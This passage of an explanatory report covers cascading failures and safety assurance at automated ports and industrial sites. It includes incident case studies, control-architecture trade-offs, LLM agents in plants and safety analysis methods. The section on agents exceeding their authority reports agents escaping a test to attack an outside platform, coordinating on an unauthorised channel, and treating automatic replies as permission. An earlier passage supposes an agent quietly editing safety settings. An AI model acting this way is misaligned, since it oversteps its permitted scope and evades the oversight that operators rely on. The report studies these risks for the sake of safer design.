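A company's office network can also be a shared cause of failure for terminals on different continents. On 27 June 2017, malware made all the applications and data of the Danish shipping group Maersk unavailable for a while. Maersk's chief executive, Søren Skou, said in the *Q2 2017 Earnings Call Transcript* (2017) that local staff had devised manual workarounds and that volumes had returned to normal after two weeks. Maersk's *Interim Report Q2 2017* (2017) put the expected cost at $200 million to $300 million.

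The attack disrupted 17 terminals, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk*. Some had to set aside extra storage for export containers because staff couldn't reach the booking data. Three days after the attack, Maersk's port operator, APM Terminals, reported in its *Cyber-attack update* (2017) that terminals in Spain, India and Argentina were among those that had reopened at reduced productivity. The terminals in Los Angeles and Elizabeth, New Jersey, were still expanding their gate services, and Maasvlakte II in Rotterdam remained "heavily impacted".

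Maasvlakte II, a fully automated terminal, suspended ship work for a full week, Offshore Energy's *Maersk* reports. The terminal restarted in stages. It planned to release imports by road from 3 July, according to Fortune (2017). By 5 July its gate was also taking exports, and it expected to start work on ships and trains the next day, HeavyLiftPFI reports.

Elsewhere, workers used WhatsApp and Post-it notes to get goods moving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017). Maersk and its partner found other ways to exchange loading lists and ship plans (MSC, *Customer Update*, 2017). The total number of delayed containers is unconfirmed. Maersk's chairman said that volumes fell by only 20% during ten days without IT and that people handled the rest manually (iTnews, *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya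 infection*).

Maersk described an attack on its business applications, and no one has confirmed whether it also reached the controls of any crane or guided vehicle. The machines at Maasvlakte II may have been in working order but without usable instructions. That would help to explain why an automated terminal was among the slowest to recover, since guided vehicles, unlike drivers, can't work from a handwritten list.

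Five container terminals at Nagoya in Japan shared one terminal operating system, which was also linked to their handling machines and gates, according to *コンテナターミナルにおける情報セキュリティ対策等検討委員会の設置と進捗* (2023), slides from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT). An attack hit this system, and it stopped at about 6:30 a.m. on 4 July 2023. The port shut the gates at all five terminals but kept loading and unloading ships using printed instructions.

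MLIT's final report, *コンテナターミナルにおける情報セキュリティ対策等検討委員会 取りまとめ*, estimates that the stoppage affected about 20,000 containers. The stoppage also delayed 37 ships by up to about 24 hours, but no ship is thought to have skipped the port. The ministry attributes this to staff who had worked there before operations were computerised, but it also records a warning that preparing to do everything manually would be unrealistic.

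Technicians had restored each main part of the system by 7:15 on 6 July, but the parts couldn't exchange data properly for another seven hours. Staff then had to compare the records with the containers in the yards. The terminals reopened one by one that afternoon and evening, the last nearly 60 hours after the failure. The ministry reports no damage to the machines' own controls.

The stoppage also reached factories. The ministry cites press reports that four Toyota sites halted work. Lloyd's List's *Japan's largest port Nagoya gradually resumes operation after hacker attack* reports that Toyota planned to stop a packaging line for export parts on 7 July, the day after the port reopened. Toyota lacked a way to ship its goods out, so extra stocks of incoming parts wouldn't have solved this.

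In Australia, the response to an attack, rather than the attack itself, disrupted port terminals. DP World's *Cybersecurity Incident* (2023) says the company found an intruder in its corporate network on 10 November and disconnected the network from the internet to contain the breach. This cut the external communications that its terminals in Brisbane, Fremantle, Melbourne and Sydney needed for landside work. Ships could still unload, but trucks couldn't enter or leave, a company director said in The Record's *Australian ports operator recovering after major cyber incident* (2023).

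The shutdown began at 10 a.m., according to *DP World hack strands 30,000 shipping containers* (Wiggins, Bonyhady and colleagues, 2023), and DP World says it returned to full operations at 9 a.m. on Monday, about 71 hours later. "Full operations" overstated the recovery, since the company expected to move out only 5,000 containers that day, less than a quarter of the typical daily volume nationwide (Insurance Journal, 2023). On Tuesday the terminals were concentrating on delivering imports and accepting only some exports, depending on the ship, according to Maersk's customer notice *14 November 2023* (2023).

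The terminals cleared the backlog of 30,137 containers seven days after reopening, according to *Integrated Incident Response* (2025), a case study by CyberCX, which DP World hired to help. That is about 4,300 containers a day on top of any new arrivals, so the terminals must have had considerable spare capacity. DP World describes a breach of its corporate network and reports no attack on machine controls.

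None of the three incidents shows how long a port would take to recover if an attacker damaged the controls of its machines. Technicians might then have to check each crane and vehicle before anyone could work near it, which could take far longer than restoring data.

### When one plant sets off another

In an industrial park, a failure can also spread as heat, flying metal or gas. Fire can weaken a neighbour's tank until it leaks. A rough formula for the heat reaching a surface is

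q = f · Q / (4πr²)

where Q is the rate at which the fire releases heat, f is the share it gives off as radiation and r is the distance. Take a 500-megawatt fire that radiates 30% of its heat. A tank 20 metres away receives about 30 kilowatts per square metre, and one 40 metres away receives about 7.5. Engineers often treat 15 as the level at which an ordinary storage tank may fail after ten minutes or more. Doubling the distance would probably save the second tank in this example, although the formula is unreliable close to the flames and wind can tilt a fire towards its neighbour.

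An explosion leaves no time to respond because the pressure wave can break pipes and tanks within moments. Fragments may travel much farther than the fire. A toxic release may force operators at the neighbouring plant to evacuate even if the plant is undamaged. Automatic control helps in that case, provided the plant can shut itself down safely with nobody in the control room.

The fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in England on 11 December 2005 spread from one company's site to another's. *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011), a report by British regulators, describes the causes. Petrol was flowing by pipeline into a tank whose level gauge had stuck. The tank's ordinary alarms depended on that gauge, so none sounded. A separate switch should have stopped the flow when the level got too high, but it failed because nobody had fitted the padlock that kept its test lever in the right position.

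More than 250,000 litres of petrol overflowed, and the vapour spread beyond the depot and exploded. The fire burned for days and engulfed more than 20 tanks, including some on a pipeline company's neighbouring site. It injured 43 people but killed nobody. The depot also supplied jet fuel to Heathrow Airport, which had to ration it afterwards. Greater distance and working safeguards could have limited the fire, but only spare fuel or another supply route could have protected the airport.

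### Perrow's argument and the reply

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people design and run them. He considered this likely in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't readily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly, or with so little slack, that people can't stop a fault from spreading. Several small failures can then combine into an accident that none of them explains alone. Perrow called this a system accident, or a normal accident, because it follows from the way the system is built.

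Buncefield doesn't fit Perrow's idea very well, since engineers had foreseen that a tank might overflow and had fitted safeguards against it. Grangemouth in 2000 is a closer fit. A power cable failed there, which led, by way of flooded tunnels and a closed drain, to a burst steam main. An engineer checking only the cable or only the drain would probably not have predicted the burst main.

Perrow classed chemical plants as complex and tightly coupled, and railways as tightly coupled but simpler. Connecting a railway to a port and a chemical park could create a system more complex than any of its parts, and shared software would add more connections. Perrow also warned that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding parts that interact.

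Other researchers replied that some organisations run dangerous, complicated systems with very few accidents. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied flight operations on US aircraft carriers in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). They found that crews trained constantly and checked one another's work. During busy periods, whoever had the relevant knowledge made the decisions, whatever their rank, and even the most junior person on deck could suspend flying. The group also studied air traffic control and electricity supply.

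This is good evidence that organisation matters, but it doesn't refute Perrow, because an accident can remain possible even if an organisation goes a long time without one. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of US nuclear weapons and found enough near-disasters to side mostly with Perrow. Perrow's theory also has a weakness, because nobody has a reliable measure of complexity or coupling, and it is easy to call a system complex after it has failed.

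The reply is probably less reassuring for an automated port than for an aircraft carrier, because the carrier's record depends on large numbers of trained people who watch each other closely, and an automated site employs fewer of them. However, the coupling can be loosened. Keeping three days of stock in a warehouse gives people three days to understand a fault, even if the software remains just as complex.

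### One controller or several?

Perrow thought that tight coupling calls for central control, because everybody has to respond quickly and in step, but that complexity calls for local control, because only people close to the trouble can work out what is happening. Designers of linked sites face much the same choice with software.

A central controller can use information from the entire chain. When a terminal reopens, the controller can send the first containers to a factory with five hours of stock left, ahead of one with five days, and keep trucks at their depots until the gates are ready. Separate controllers lack this information, and each might respond to the shortage by ordering extra, which would send a surge through the port a few days later.

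But a central controller can also pass a wrong reading or a bad order to every site. Suppose five terminals each have their own operating system, and each system fails once in ten years. Some terminal then stops about once every two years, and the other four may be able to take its ships. If all five share one system with the same failure rate, it fails only once in ten years, but each failure closes all five. Terminal closures average one every two years in both cases, but a shared failure leaves nowhere nearby to send the cargo, as happened at Nagoya.

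A shared system might fail less often, because five terminals together can afford better engineers and backups than any one of them could alone. But it is safer overall only if the gain in reliability outweighs the much greater damage from each failure.

In the more promising design, the central controller proposes a plan and each site enforces its own limits. A chemical plant could keep the steam its reactor needs for a safe shutdown, and a terminal could refuse more trucks than its lanes can hold. Each plan would have an expiry time. If a site lost its link to the central controller, it would follow the last plan until it expired, then switch to simple local rules. The site would run less efficiently under those rules, but it wouldn't have to wait for orders.

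A site can test how long it can keep working without an external link by cutting the link during a quiet shift. DP World had to disconnect its Australian terminals' network from the internet to contain an intruder, and that stopped the trucks. If the gates had held a protected local copy of the bookings and release permissions, some trucks might have kept moving over the weekend.

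## Would a general-purpose AI in charge change the risks?

The controllers described so far mostly choose among actions that engineers listed in advance. A general-purpose language-model agent can also write its own plans and use any software tool its account can reach. It might handle an unforeseen event, such as a flooded yard, better than a narrow controller would, but it could also cause accidents that nobody had thought to guard against. It is unconfirmed whether any port, freight corridor or industrial park has put such an agent in charge. The evidence comes mainly from simulated plants, two power stations and tests of hacking ability.

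### Fixed lists and open-ended plans

In the earlier quay crane example, a narrow optimiser maximising moves per hour controls two settings, the gap between vehicles and the number of days between brake checks. The 13 possible gaps and 30 possible intervals make 390 combinations, so an engineer can try them all in a simulator and forbid the dangerous ones.

A general-purpose agent with the same goal might have 20 software tools, including email, the maintenance calendar and the configuration files. A six-step plan that uses one tool per step could call them in 20⁶, or 64 million, different sequences, and variations in what the agent writes in each message would add more possibilities. The agent could ask a contractor to postpone an inspection, or edit the file that stores the minimum gap. Nobody would have listed either step as a control action, and both could look like ordinary office work.

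The agent can do this without a hidden motive, because its goal leaves out something that matters, as the optimiser's did, and it has many more ways to pursue that goal. But the same freedom is useful when the right response is one nobody listed in advance, such as borrowing a neighbouring terminal's crane.

Narrow software can surprise people too, as it did at Yokkaichi, but the controller there could only set certain valves within fixed limits.

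### What agents do at industrial sites

The best-documented installation is an LLM assistant that GE Vernova put into two gas power plants. Fu and Gabriel (2026), who work for the company, describe it in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*. After an emergency shutdown, an engineer has to trace the signal back through the plant's control logic, which can take hours. The assistant does the tracing and explains the result in plain language, but it cannot change the plant's controls.

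The developers had first given the models more to do. In one prototype, a model read the control logic from a 6,979-page printout, and only about half of the connections it extracted were correct. The team then learned from controls engineers that the system could export the same information as a table. In another prototype, a language model planned its own searches. The team replaced this planning with eight fixed search operations, which used a twentieth of the tokens on average and took a third of the time in a test of 40 questions. The language model now words the answers and interprets questions that simple rules can't classify. The developers were assessing their own product, but reporting two failures makes their account more credible.

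Other companies use AI as an adviser. In a Honeywell pilot with TotalEnergies, software has predicted steam disturbances and, since January 2026, given guidance on alarms, according to Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery*. Whether that software includes a language model is unconfirmed. Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at Dow, says in Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* that operators must turn off an AI adviser when they can't explain its output.

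Agents can also write control code, but *From Detection to Action* (2026) concludes that such abilities don't yet provide fault handling that a safety-critical plant could deploy. PortAgent, the scheduling and dispatch example described earlier, ran on a desktop computer, and its use at a working terminal is unconfirmed.

Direct control by language models is mostly experimental. In *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, Nogueira and Skogestad (2026) assigned a language-model operator to each control loop in a dairy barn's ventilation. The models acted every five minutes over a four-day scenario, and fixed rules could settle any conflict between them, regardless of what they proposed. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports a feasibility test in which agents could issue suitable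 commands in a modular production environment.

A five-minute cycle is far too slow to steer a yard vehicle, so an agent at a port would more likely assign work or plan across sites and leave the driving to faster software.

### Checking each action first

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) tested whether checks make agents more reliable. They simulated a chemical plant with ordinary controllers and 11 independent protective functions that could shut it down. The agents could do what an operator does, such as starting a standby pump or reducing the feed, but couldn't bypass these functions. Each agent faced 20 scenarios with one or more faults.

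Without an agent, 18 scenarios ended in a plant stop. With checks on their actions, agents using three of the four language models cut that number to between five and eight. With the fourth model, Llama 3.2 3B, the result depended heavily on the type of check.

| Arrangement with Llama 3.2 3B | Plant stops in 20 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Agent with no check except that the command could run | 13 |
| Another language model judged each action | 15 |
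| Fixed rules tested each action | 7 |

The difference between 13 and 15 could easily be chance, but the fixed rules seem to have helped. In four scenarios where the plant lost condenser cooling, none of the single actions the researchers tried would have saved it. Five stops may therefore be close to the best possible result.

However, a plant stop in this study usually means that the protection system worked as intended. Fewer stops mean less lost production, but they don't show that the plant is safer, and an agent that keeps a faulty plant running could bring it closer to an accident.

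One way to check an action is to simulate its consequences before carrying it out. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), a copy of the simulated plant runs 30 minutes ahead and checks the results against nine limits, because targets that look reasonable can become dangerous a few cycles later. The paper recommends conventional predictive control by default, with a checked language model only where the plan has to change. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) also calls for an external check on every proposal. A simulator can miss a danger when it differs from the real plant, a problem the distillation study avoided by using the same model for the plant and the simulator.

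A check also gets weaker if the agent can keep trying. Suppose it misses 1% of unsafe plans, and the agent submits n different ones. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

or about 10% after ten attempts and 39% after 50. The system should therefore stop the agent after a few rejections and call a person.

### The 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology

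In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, led by CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, published joint guidance on AI in operational technology. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They warn that such models can produce plausible but false information, and that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own. They hold people ultimately responsible for physical safety, whatever tools those people use.

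In voluntary guidance, they advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before staff notice. They also advise that operators be able to return to conventional automation or manual working, and that logs record the AI's actions under a separate identity. Where possible, the plant should send data to the AI instead of giving it lasting access to the control network.

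It is hard to keep a language model away from safety decisions. The agencies list maintenance scheduling among the tasks language models can help with, and say companies typically use these models in business systems. But an agent with access only to the maintenance calendar could delay brake checks, as the optimiser did at the quay crane. The advice to keep a person in the loop also has a limit, because a dispatcher at a busy terminal can't examine every job.

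### Agents that exceeded their authority

Two investigations in 2026 suggest that telling an agent where it may act isn't enough to keep it there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from an internal cyber test and spent several days breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents coordinated on a message board that nobody had authorised.

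The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model still did this occasionally after AISI had explicitly stated the permitted scope. It often asked for permission and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

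OpenAI claims that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found the reverse in its own simulations. The two organisations used different tests, so both results may be accurate. If they are, a good score on one test is weak evidence of how the model will behave in another setting.

At a physical site, blocking an AI agent's account from opening the brake settings is a stronger safeguard than telling the agent not to touch them. The site also needs to restrict the messages agents can send, because an agent can act through other agents or through contractors. An automatic acknowledgement should never count as permission to restart a vehicle or open a valve.

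Neither investigation put an agent in charge of cranes or trucks, so the measured rates can't show how often a dispatching agent would exceed its authority. The tests involved computer networks, AISI had switched off safeguards that block cyberattacks, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation. A spring-loaded relief valve would still open regardless of what messages the agent sent. However, restoring a backup can't repair physical damage, which can be impossible to undo.

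Any such measurement also goes out of date quickly. AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. That is evidence that the new model is more skilled, but it doesn't show whether the model is better at staying within its authority.

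### Factories that build more factories

If AI could do all the work that people do, the number of automated sites might grow very quickly. Factories today need workers as well as machines, so the supply of workers limits how many factories can run. Robots that could build and staff new factories would remove that limit.

Davidson and Hadshar set out this idea in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They expect AI to direct human workers first, perhaps raising physical output about tenfold through better workers, better-run firms and more people in manual jobs. Robots would then take over the physical work, and very small machines might eventually build things much faster.

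One estimate of early growth compares the value of factories and machines with what they produce in a year. In US manufacturing in 2022, that ratio was about 2.1, which suggests a doubling time of roughly two years. The estimate shortens this to about a year because robots could work day and night and AI could manage production better.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses a more detailed method. He takes US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017, along with the equipment each one held. He then calculates the fastest rate at which they could all expand together if they reinvested their output. For a single industry, a simplified version is

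g = (1 − a) / b

where g is the yearly growth rate, a is the share of output that goes on materials and wear, and b is the equipment needed for each unit of yearly output. If a is 0.4 and b is 1, output grows by 60% a year and, with continuous compounding, doubles in about 14 months. Binder assumes AI that can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost, and robots that it can control. He doesn't assume any other new technology, and he says that current AI systems are not close to this.

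| Forecast | Conditions | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Today's machines with abundant AI labour | About a year in the main text, "a few years" at the end of an appendix |
| Binder | Fully automated economy using 2017 methods | About a year |
| Binder | The same, with construction delays | Well under two years |
| Binder | Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Binder | No fossil fuels | Closer to two years than one |
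| Binder | Electricity generation, starting from today's economy | About four years, then two |
| Forethought | Eventual upper limit with much better technology | Days or weeks |

The agreement on about a year is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with helping to suggest their method.

Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold, or slightly more than four doublings, before labour ran short. His argument assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining task. If it needs experienced high-voltage electricians, labour would run short much sooner.

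On materials, Binder replies that mining is only about 1% of output, so even much costlier minerals would hardly slow growth. He expects cheap oil to run out, but thinks electricity could replace it. A factory can't make motors without copper, though, however little copper adds to the price, so the speed at which companies can open new mines matters more than minerals' share of cost. Energy looks like a tighter limit at first, since electricity's first doubling takes four years in Binder's own model.

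Land matters more in the long run. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the solar energy reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots. Capturing that much with panels that convert 20% of sunlight would mean covering a quarter of the planet's surface, an area nearly as large as all its land. Early doublings would need far less, but ports and factories also compete for particular sites.

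Binder expects regulation to delay the expansion but not stop it, because places that allowed robots would grow rich and put pressure on the rest. He may be right about factories that can move, but a deep-water port can't relocate to a country with looser rules. He also thinks AI would spread more like newly hired skilled workers than like railways. The slow spread of port automation since the 1990s is a reason to be cautious about that comparison. Better AI might have fixed Auckland's software, but rebuilding a working yard would still have been disruptive.

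Whether AI reaches the level Binder assumes matters more than whether the doubling time is one year or four. If AI does reach that level, even four years could be too short to train enough people to understand the new sites.

### Losing control through dependence

People could lose practical control of infrastructure even if every AI system obeyed them. An operator might let an agent run a port because it is cheaper, then stop training dispatchers and remove the manual equipment. Customers would hold less stock because deliveries had become reliable. The operator could still switch the agent off, but it would eventually lack the staff and equipment to run the port manually, and customers could quickly run short of goods.

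In purely financial terms, switching off a suspect system makes sense when

p > C / H

where p is the chance that the fault is real, H is the damage it would cause and C is the cost of the shutdown. Suppose the damage would be $20 million. If people can handle most of the cargo, a five-day shutdown might cost $2 million, so it is worthwhile when the chance of a fault exceeds 10%. If the drivers have gone and customers hold little stock, it might cost $12 million. The operator would then need to be more than 60% sure, although the off switch works as well as before.

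CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and their partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose manual skills and miss safety information that the AI has missed. General-purpose agents could worsen this loss of skills by replacing the engineers who diagnose and repair the controls. The GE Vernova assistant does work that used to need a senior engineer, so a plant might train fewer of them. But it could also help junior engineers learn, because it shows the connections behind each answer.

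People can depend on a system and still control it. They rely on electricity, for example, but engineers can still repair and redesign the grid. The operators of a port that relies on AI keep some control if they can go back to an earlier version, use conventional automation or change supplier. Changing supplier would help much less if every product used the same underlying model.

Past incidents give some support to both sides. Auckland could suspend its automated carriers because it still had a manual yard, and Nagoya could load ships without its computers partly because some staff remembered how. Other ports will have fewer such staff as experienced workers retire. Neither Auckland nor Nagoya depended on a general-purpose agent, so these cases show only that software is easier to switch off when a port can still work manually.

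Better evidence would come from switching the AI off in planned drills and measuring how much cargo people can move, or how much production they can maintain, and for how long. The argument that people would lose control would be stronger if that amount fell year after year, or if operators left systems running despite known faults because a shutdown cost too much. The argument would be weaker if sites regularly ran essential services without AI and their own engineers could replace a faulty model without its supplier's help.

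## How can anyone show that such a site is safe enough?

A shutdown drill shows how well a site copes without a system. Before starting the system, the operator needs good reasons to think it is acceptably safe, and usually sets them out in a safety case. The Global Mining Guidelines Group's *System Safety for Autonomous Mining*, a 2021 white paper from a network of mining companies, equipment makers and researchers, says that a safety case applies only to a particular context. For example, a vehicle that is safe inside a fenced area may be dangerous outside it.

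### A safety case for one yard vehicle

Suppose a terminal wants to run one driverless vehicle between a quay crane and a storage block, at up to 20 km/h, in any weather except fog and ice. The main claim is that the vehicle is acceptably safe under these conditions. Smaller claims support this one, and each needs evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | How the claim could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle detects a person 15 m ahead | Trials with standing, crouching and lying dummies, by day and at night | Every dummy wore a high-visibility jacket |
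| It stops within 11 m | Brake tests on wet paving with the heaviest container | The brakes were new |
| It stops when it loses its radio link | Engineers cut the link at 100 points along the route | The link never came and went, as a weak signal does |
| It stays still until a person releases it | Restart tests and a review of the code | A later update changes the restart rule |
| Nobody is in the lane while it moves | Tests of the gate switch, and entry records | Staff prop the gate open |

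The 11 m covers the distance needed for a half-second delay and a deceleration of 2 m/s², which is about 10.5 m. A reviewer should spend most of the time on the last column, because a safety case usually fails through an assumption its writers didn't check.

The Global Mining Guidelines Group expects a safety case to show that its assumptions have been confirmed and that the risk from any unresolved problem is controlled. The case should also cover people's work in both normal and degraded modes. The group suggests up to three versions, with a preliminary one once the requirements are settled, an interim one after the first design, and an operational one just before the system enters service. Only the operational version is essential, but an early draft can save a lot of money. For example, it costs almost nothing to move a walkway on a drawing, but moving it after the paving is down could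 delay the opening by weeks.

The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them already want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Its operators had a safety case, but in 2009 a public review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that it was full of errors and blamed them on a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. A terminal operator that has already bought 100 vehicles is under similar pressure to conclude that they are safe.

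### Why safe parts can make an unsafe site

Suppose the terminal also has a sound safety case for its stacking crane. If the crane loses its radio link while lowering a container, it finishes lowering it, because a hanging load is dangerous. If the vehicle loses its link, it stops at once. Both rules are sensible, and both machines pass their tests. Then one radio fault cuts both links while the vehicle is still half a metre short of its mark, and the crane lowers a 30-tonne container onto the vehicle's edge.

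Neither machine's tests would reveal this. The Global Mining Guidelines Group likewise says of mines that the safety of the components doesn't account for how they interact. The number of interactions also grows quickly. A site with n kinds of machine and software has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten kinds make 45 pairs. If each kind can be in normal operation, degraded mode or recovery, each pair has nine combinations of states, which makes 405 in total, not counting interactions among three or more kinds.

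Other industries often build a site's safety case from separate cases for its parts, which makes it clear who is responsible for each argument. This works only if somebody checks each case's assumptions against the other cases. For example, the vehicle's case depends on the lane being empty, so the case for the fence and gates has to show that they keep it empty. If the fence contractor promised only to keep road trucks out, nobody has shown that a technician on foot can't walk in.

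### A driverless depot on paper

*Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) is one of the few public analyses of a site like this. It covers a prototype for a parcel depot. A delivery driver leaves an empty van in a drop-off zone. The van then moves itself between washing, calibration, charging and loading, and a driver collects it from another zone.

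Most of the sensing and planning takes place outside the van. Lidar and cameras cover the whole depot floor. A central server predicts where vans and people will go, plans each van's path and sends it an update ten times a second. The van keeps its factory brakes, steering and throttle, and adds a radio link, a control unit, and its own radar and camera to detect nearby obstacles. People supervise from a dashboard, drivers use a phone app, and emergency buttons stop every van within 10 m. BMW and Volkswagen sites in Europe already move new cars with a similar arrangement.

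Sharing the work this way means that if the server sends the van towards a person, the van's own sensors can still trigger the brakes.

Pandey and colleagues took each function and asked what would happen if it failed, did too much, did too little or worked only intermittently. This gave eight hazards:

- loss of the van's own obstacle detection
- loss of braking
- unintended acceleration
- loss of the radio link
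- delayed messages over the link
- loss of the depot's sensors
- a wrong prediction by the server
- an emergency stop that doesn't work

All eight end in a collision with a pedestrian, so they leave out events such as a fire at a charging point or a collision between two vans.

To decide how much protection each hazard needs, Pandey and colleagues used ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. An analyst scores severity from 1 to 3, exposure (how often the situation arises) from 1 to 4, and controllability from 1 to 3, where 3 means that fewer than 90% of the people involved could avoid the harm. The standard has a lookup table for the result, but adding the scores gives the same answer:

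| Total | Rating |
|---|---|
| 10 | D |
| 9 | C |
| 8 | B |
| 7 | A |
| 6 or less | QM |

QM (quality management) means that ordinary good engineering is enough. The standard requires increasingly rigorous design, testing and review from A to D.

The analysis turns the eight hazards into six safety goals. "Slow" means below 10 mph and "fast" means 10 to 25 mph.

| Safety goal | Slow, access restricted | Fast, access restricted | Fast, people anywhere |
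|---|---|---|---|
| The van detects obstacles by itself | QM | QM | B |
| The brakes still stop the van after any single fault | QM | QM | B |
| The van can't exceed set limits on speed and acceleration | A | A | C |
| The radio link is robust and monitored | QM | QM | A |
| The depot's sensors detect obstacles in the van's path | QM | A | C |
| An emergency stop is always available | QM | A | C |

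Pandey and colleagues conclude that a depot should start with slow vans and restricted access, then raise the speed, and only later let people walk freely among fast vans. That is good advice, but the ratings are less reliable than they look in the table.

Much of the improvement comes from keeping people out, yet none of the six goals requires that the fence or gates work. If somebody props a gate open, the depot moves from the middle column to the right-hand one, but its equipment still meets only the lower rating. The table also has no column for slow vans in a yard where people can be anywhere, although many operators would probably like to run a yard that way.

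The ratings for the van's obstacle detection and brakes are questionable too. Pandey and colleagues keep both at B because, they argue, automatic emergency braking makes a collision partly avoidable. But emergency braking needs both detection and brakes to work, so it can't make up for losing either. Raising one of the three scores by a single step would change B to C, or C to D.

There is also an arithmetic mistake. The van must stop if messages from the server are missing or late by more than three seconds, a limit chosen because a van at 15 mph would supposedly cover 10 m, the range of its own sensors, in that time. It would actually cover about 20 m. Braking at 4 m/s² takes another 5.6 m, so to stop within 10 m the van would have to start braking after about 0.65 seconds, or six missed messages. The van's own obstacle detection still works in the meantime, so the mistake wouldn't cause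 a collision by itself, but it removes a margin that the designers thought they had.

The system's stated maximum speed is 15 mph, but the fast scenarios go up to 25 mph. The paper treats the higher speed as an ordinary operating mode, though analysing it makes sense as a check on what happens if the limiter fails.

So far, the analysis shows what the depot would have to achieve but gives no evidence that the depot achieves it. Pandey and colleagues leave three jobs for later: assigning detailed safety requirements to each part of the design, working out how individual components can fail, and testing the real control hardware against a simulated depot.

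### One hazard, step by step

All eight of the depot's hazards begin with something that fails or works badly. Leveson's hazard-analysis procedure, system-theoretic process analysis, also covers accidents in which every part works. It has four steps, and one of the depot's requirements is a good test of the procedure.

The analysts start with the harm they want to prevent, here an injury to a worker. They then identify the hazard that leads to it, a van moving while someone is too close for it to stop in time. From this hazard they derive the rule that no van may start until its path is clear.

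Next they draw the control structure, showing who can command what and what information comes back. The depot's operator oversees the server, the server sends paths to the van's control unit, and the control unit works the brakes and motor. Position, speed and sensor readings travel the other way.

They then ask when each command would be unsafe. Telling a van to follow a path is unsafe if a technician is in the way, or if the command comes before the sensors have scanned the floor after a restart. It is also unsafe for the van to keep following an old path for too long after the link fails. Withholding the command leaves the van parked, which is harmless unless it blocks a fire exit.

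The last step is to work out how an unsafe command could arise. The depot's requirements say that the server must keep a record of the last ten seconds so that it can resume from the recorded state after a power failure. Suppose the power fails for four minutes, and during that time a technician walks in and crouches beside a van's rear wheel. When the power returns, the server reads its record, which shows an empty lane, and sends the van a command to continue. The van's own sensors face forward and don't detect the technician.

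No component has failed by the time the van moves. The server has worked as designed, as did the trucks in Report 286 when they resumed their last command. The analysis therefore leads to a new requirement for restarting after a power failure. The server may use the old record to find its vans but not to move them. It must scan the floor again, and a person must release each van.

The procedure doesn't estimate how likely the accident is, so a manager with 200 such scenarios still has to decide which to deal with first. Its results also depend on who takes part. An analyst who has never recovered a stopped vehicle might not think of somebody crouching beside a wheel, which is a good reason to invite the technicians.

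### What the standards cover

No single standard covers a driverless port, so engineers have to combine several.

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves open at a port |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electronic and software systems that carry out safety functions | Accidents in which every part works as specified |
| ISO 21448 | Road-vehicle hazards that arise without a fault, such as a camera that takes a shadow for a clear lane | Cranes, gates and the site as a whole |
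| UL 4600 | What a safety case for an autonomous product should contain | How much risk is acceptable |
| ISO 17757 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, with their supporting systems | Visiting road trucks and the handover of containers |

IEC 61508 sets four safety integrity levels. For a function that works continuously, level 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and each higher level cuts the limit by a factor of ten. A fleet of 100 vehicles that each work 6,000 hours a year runs for 600,000 hours a year in total, so at the limit for level 1, a braking function could fail dangerously six times a year across the fleet. At the limit for level 3, it would fail about once in 17 years.

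ISO's mining standard, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), may be the closest match for a port. It covers infrastructure and software as well as the machines, and many of its provisions can apply to other autonomous machines on a worksite. It excludes remote control, which has its own standard, unless the remote control is part of the autonomous system. ISO confirmed this second edition as current in 2024.

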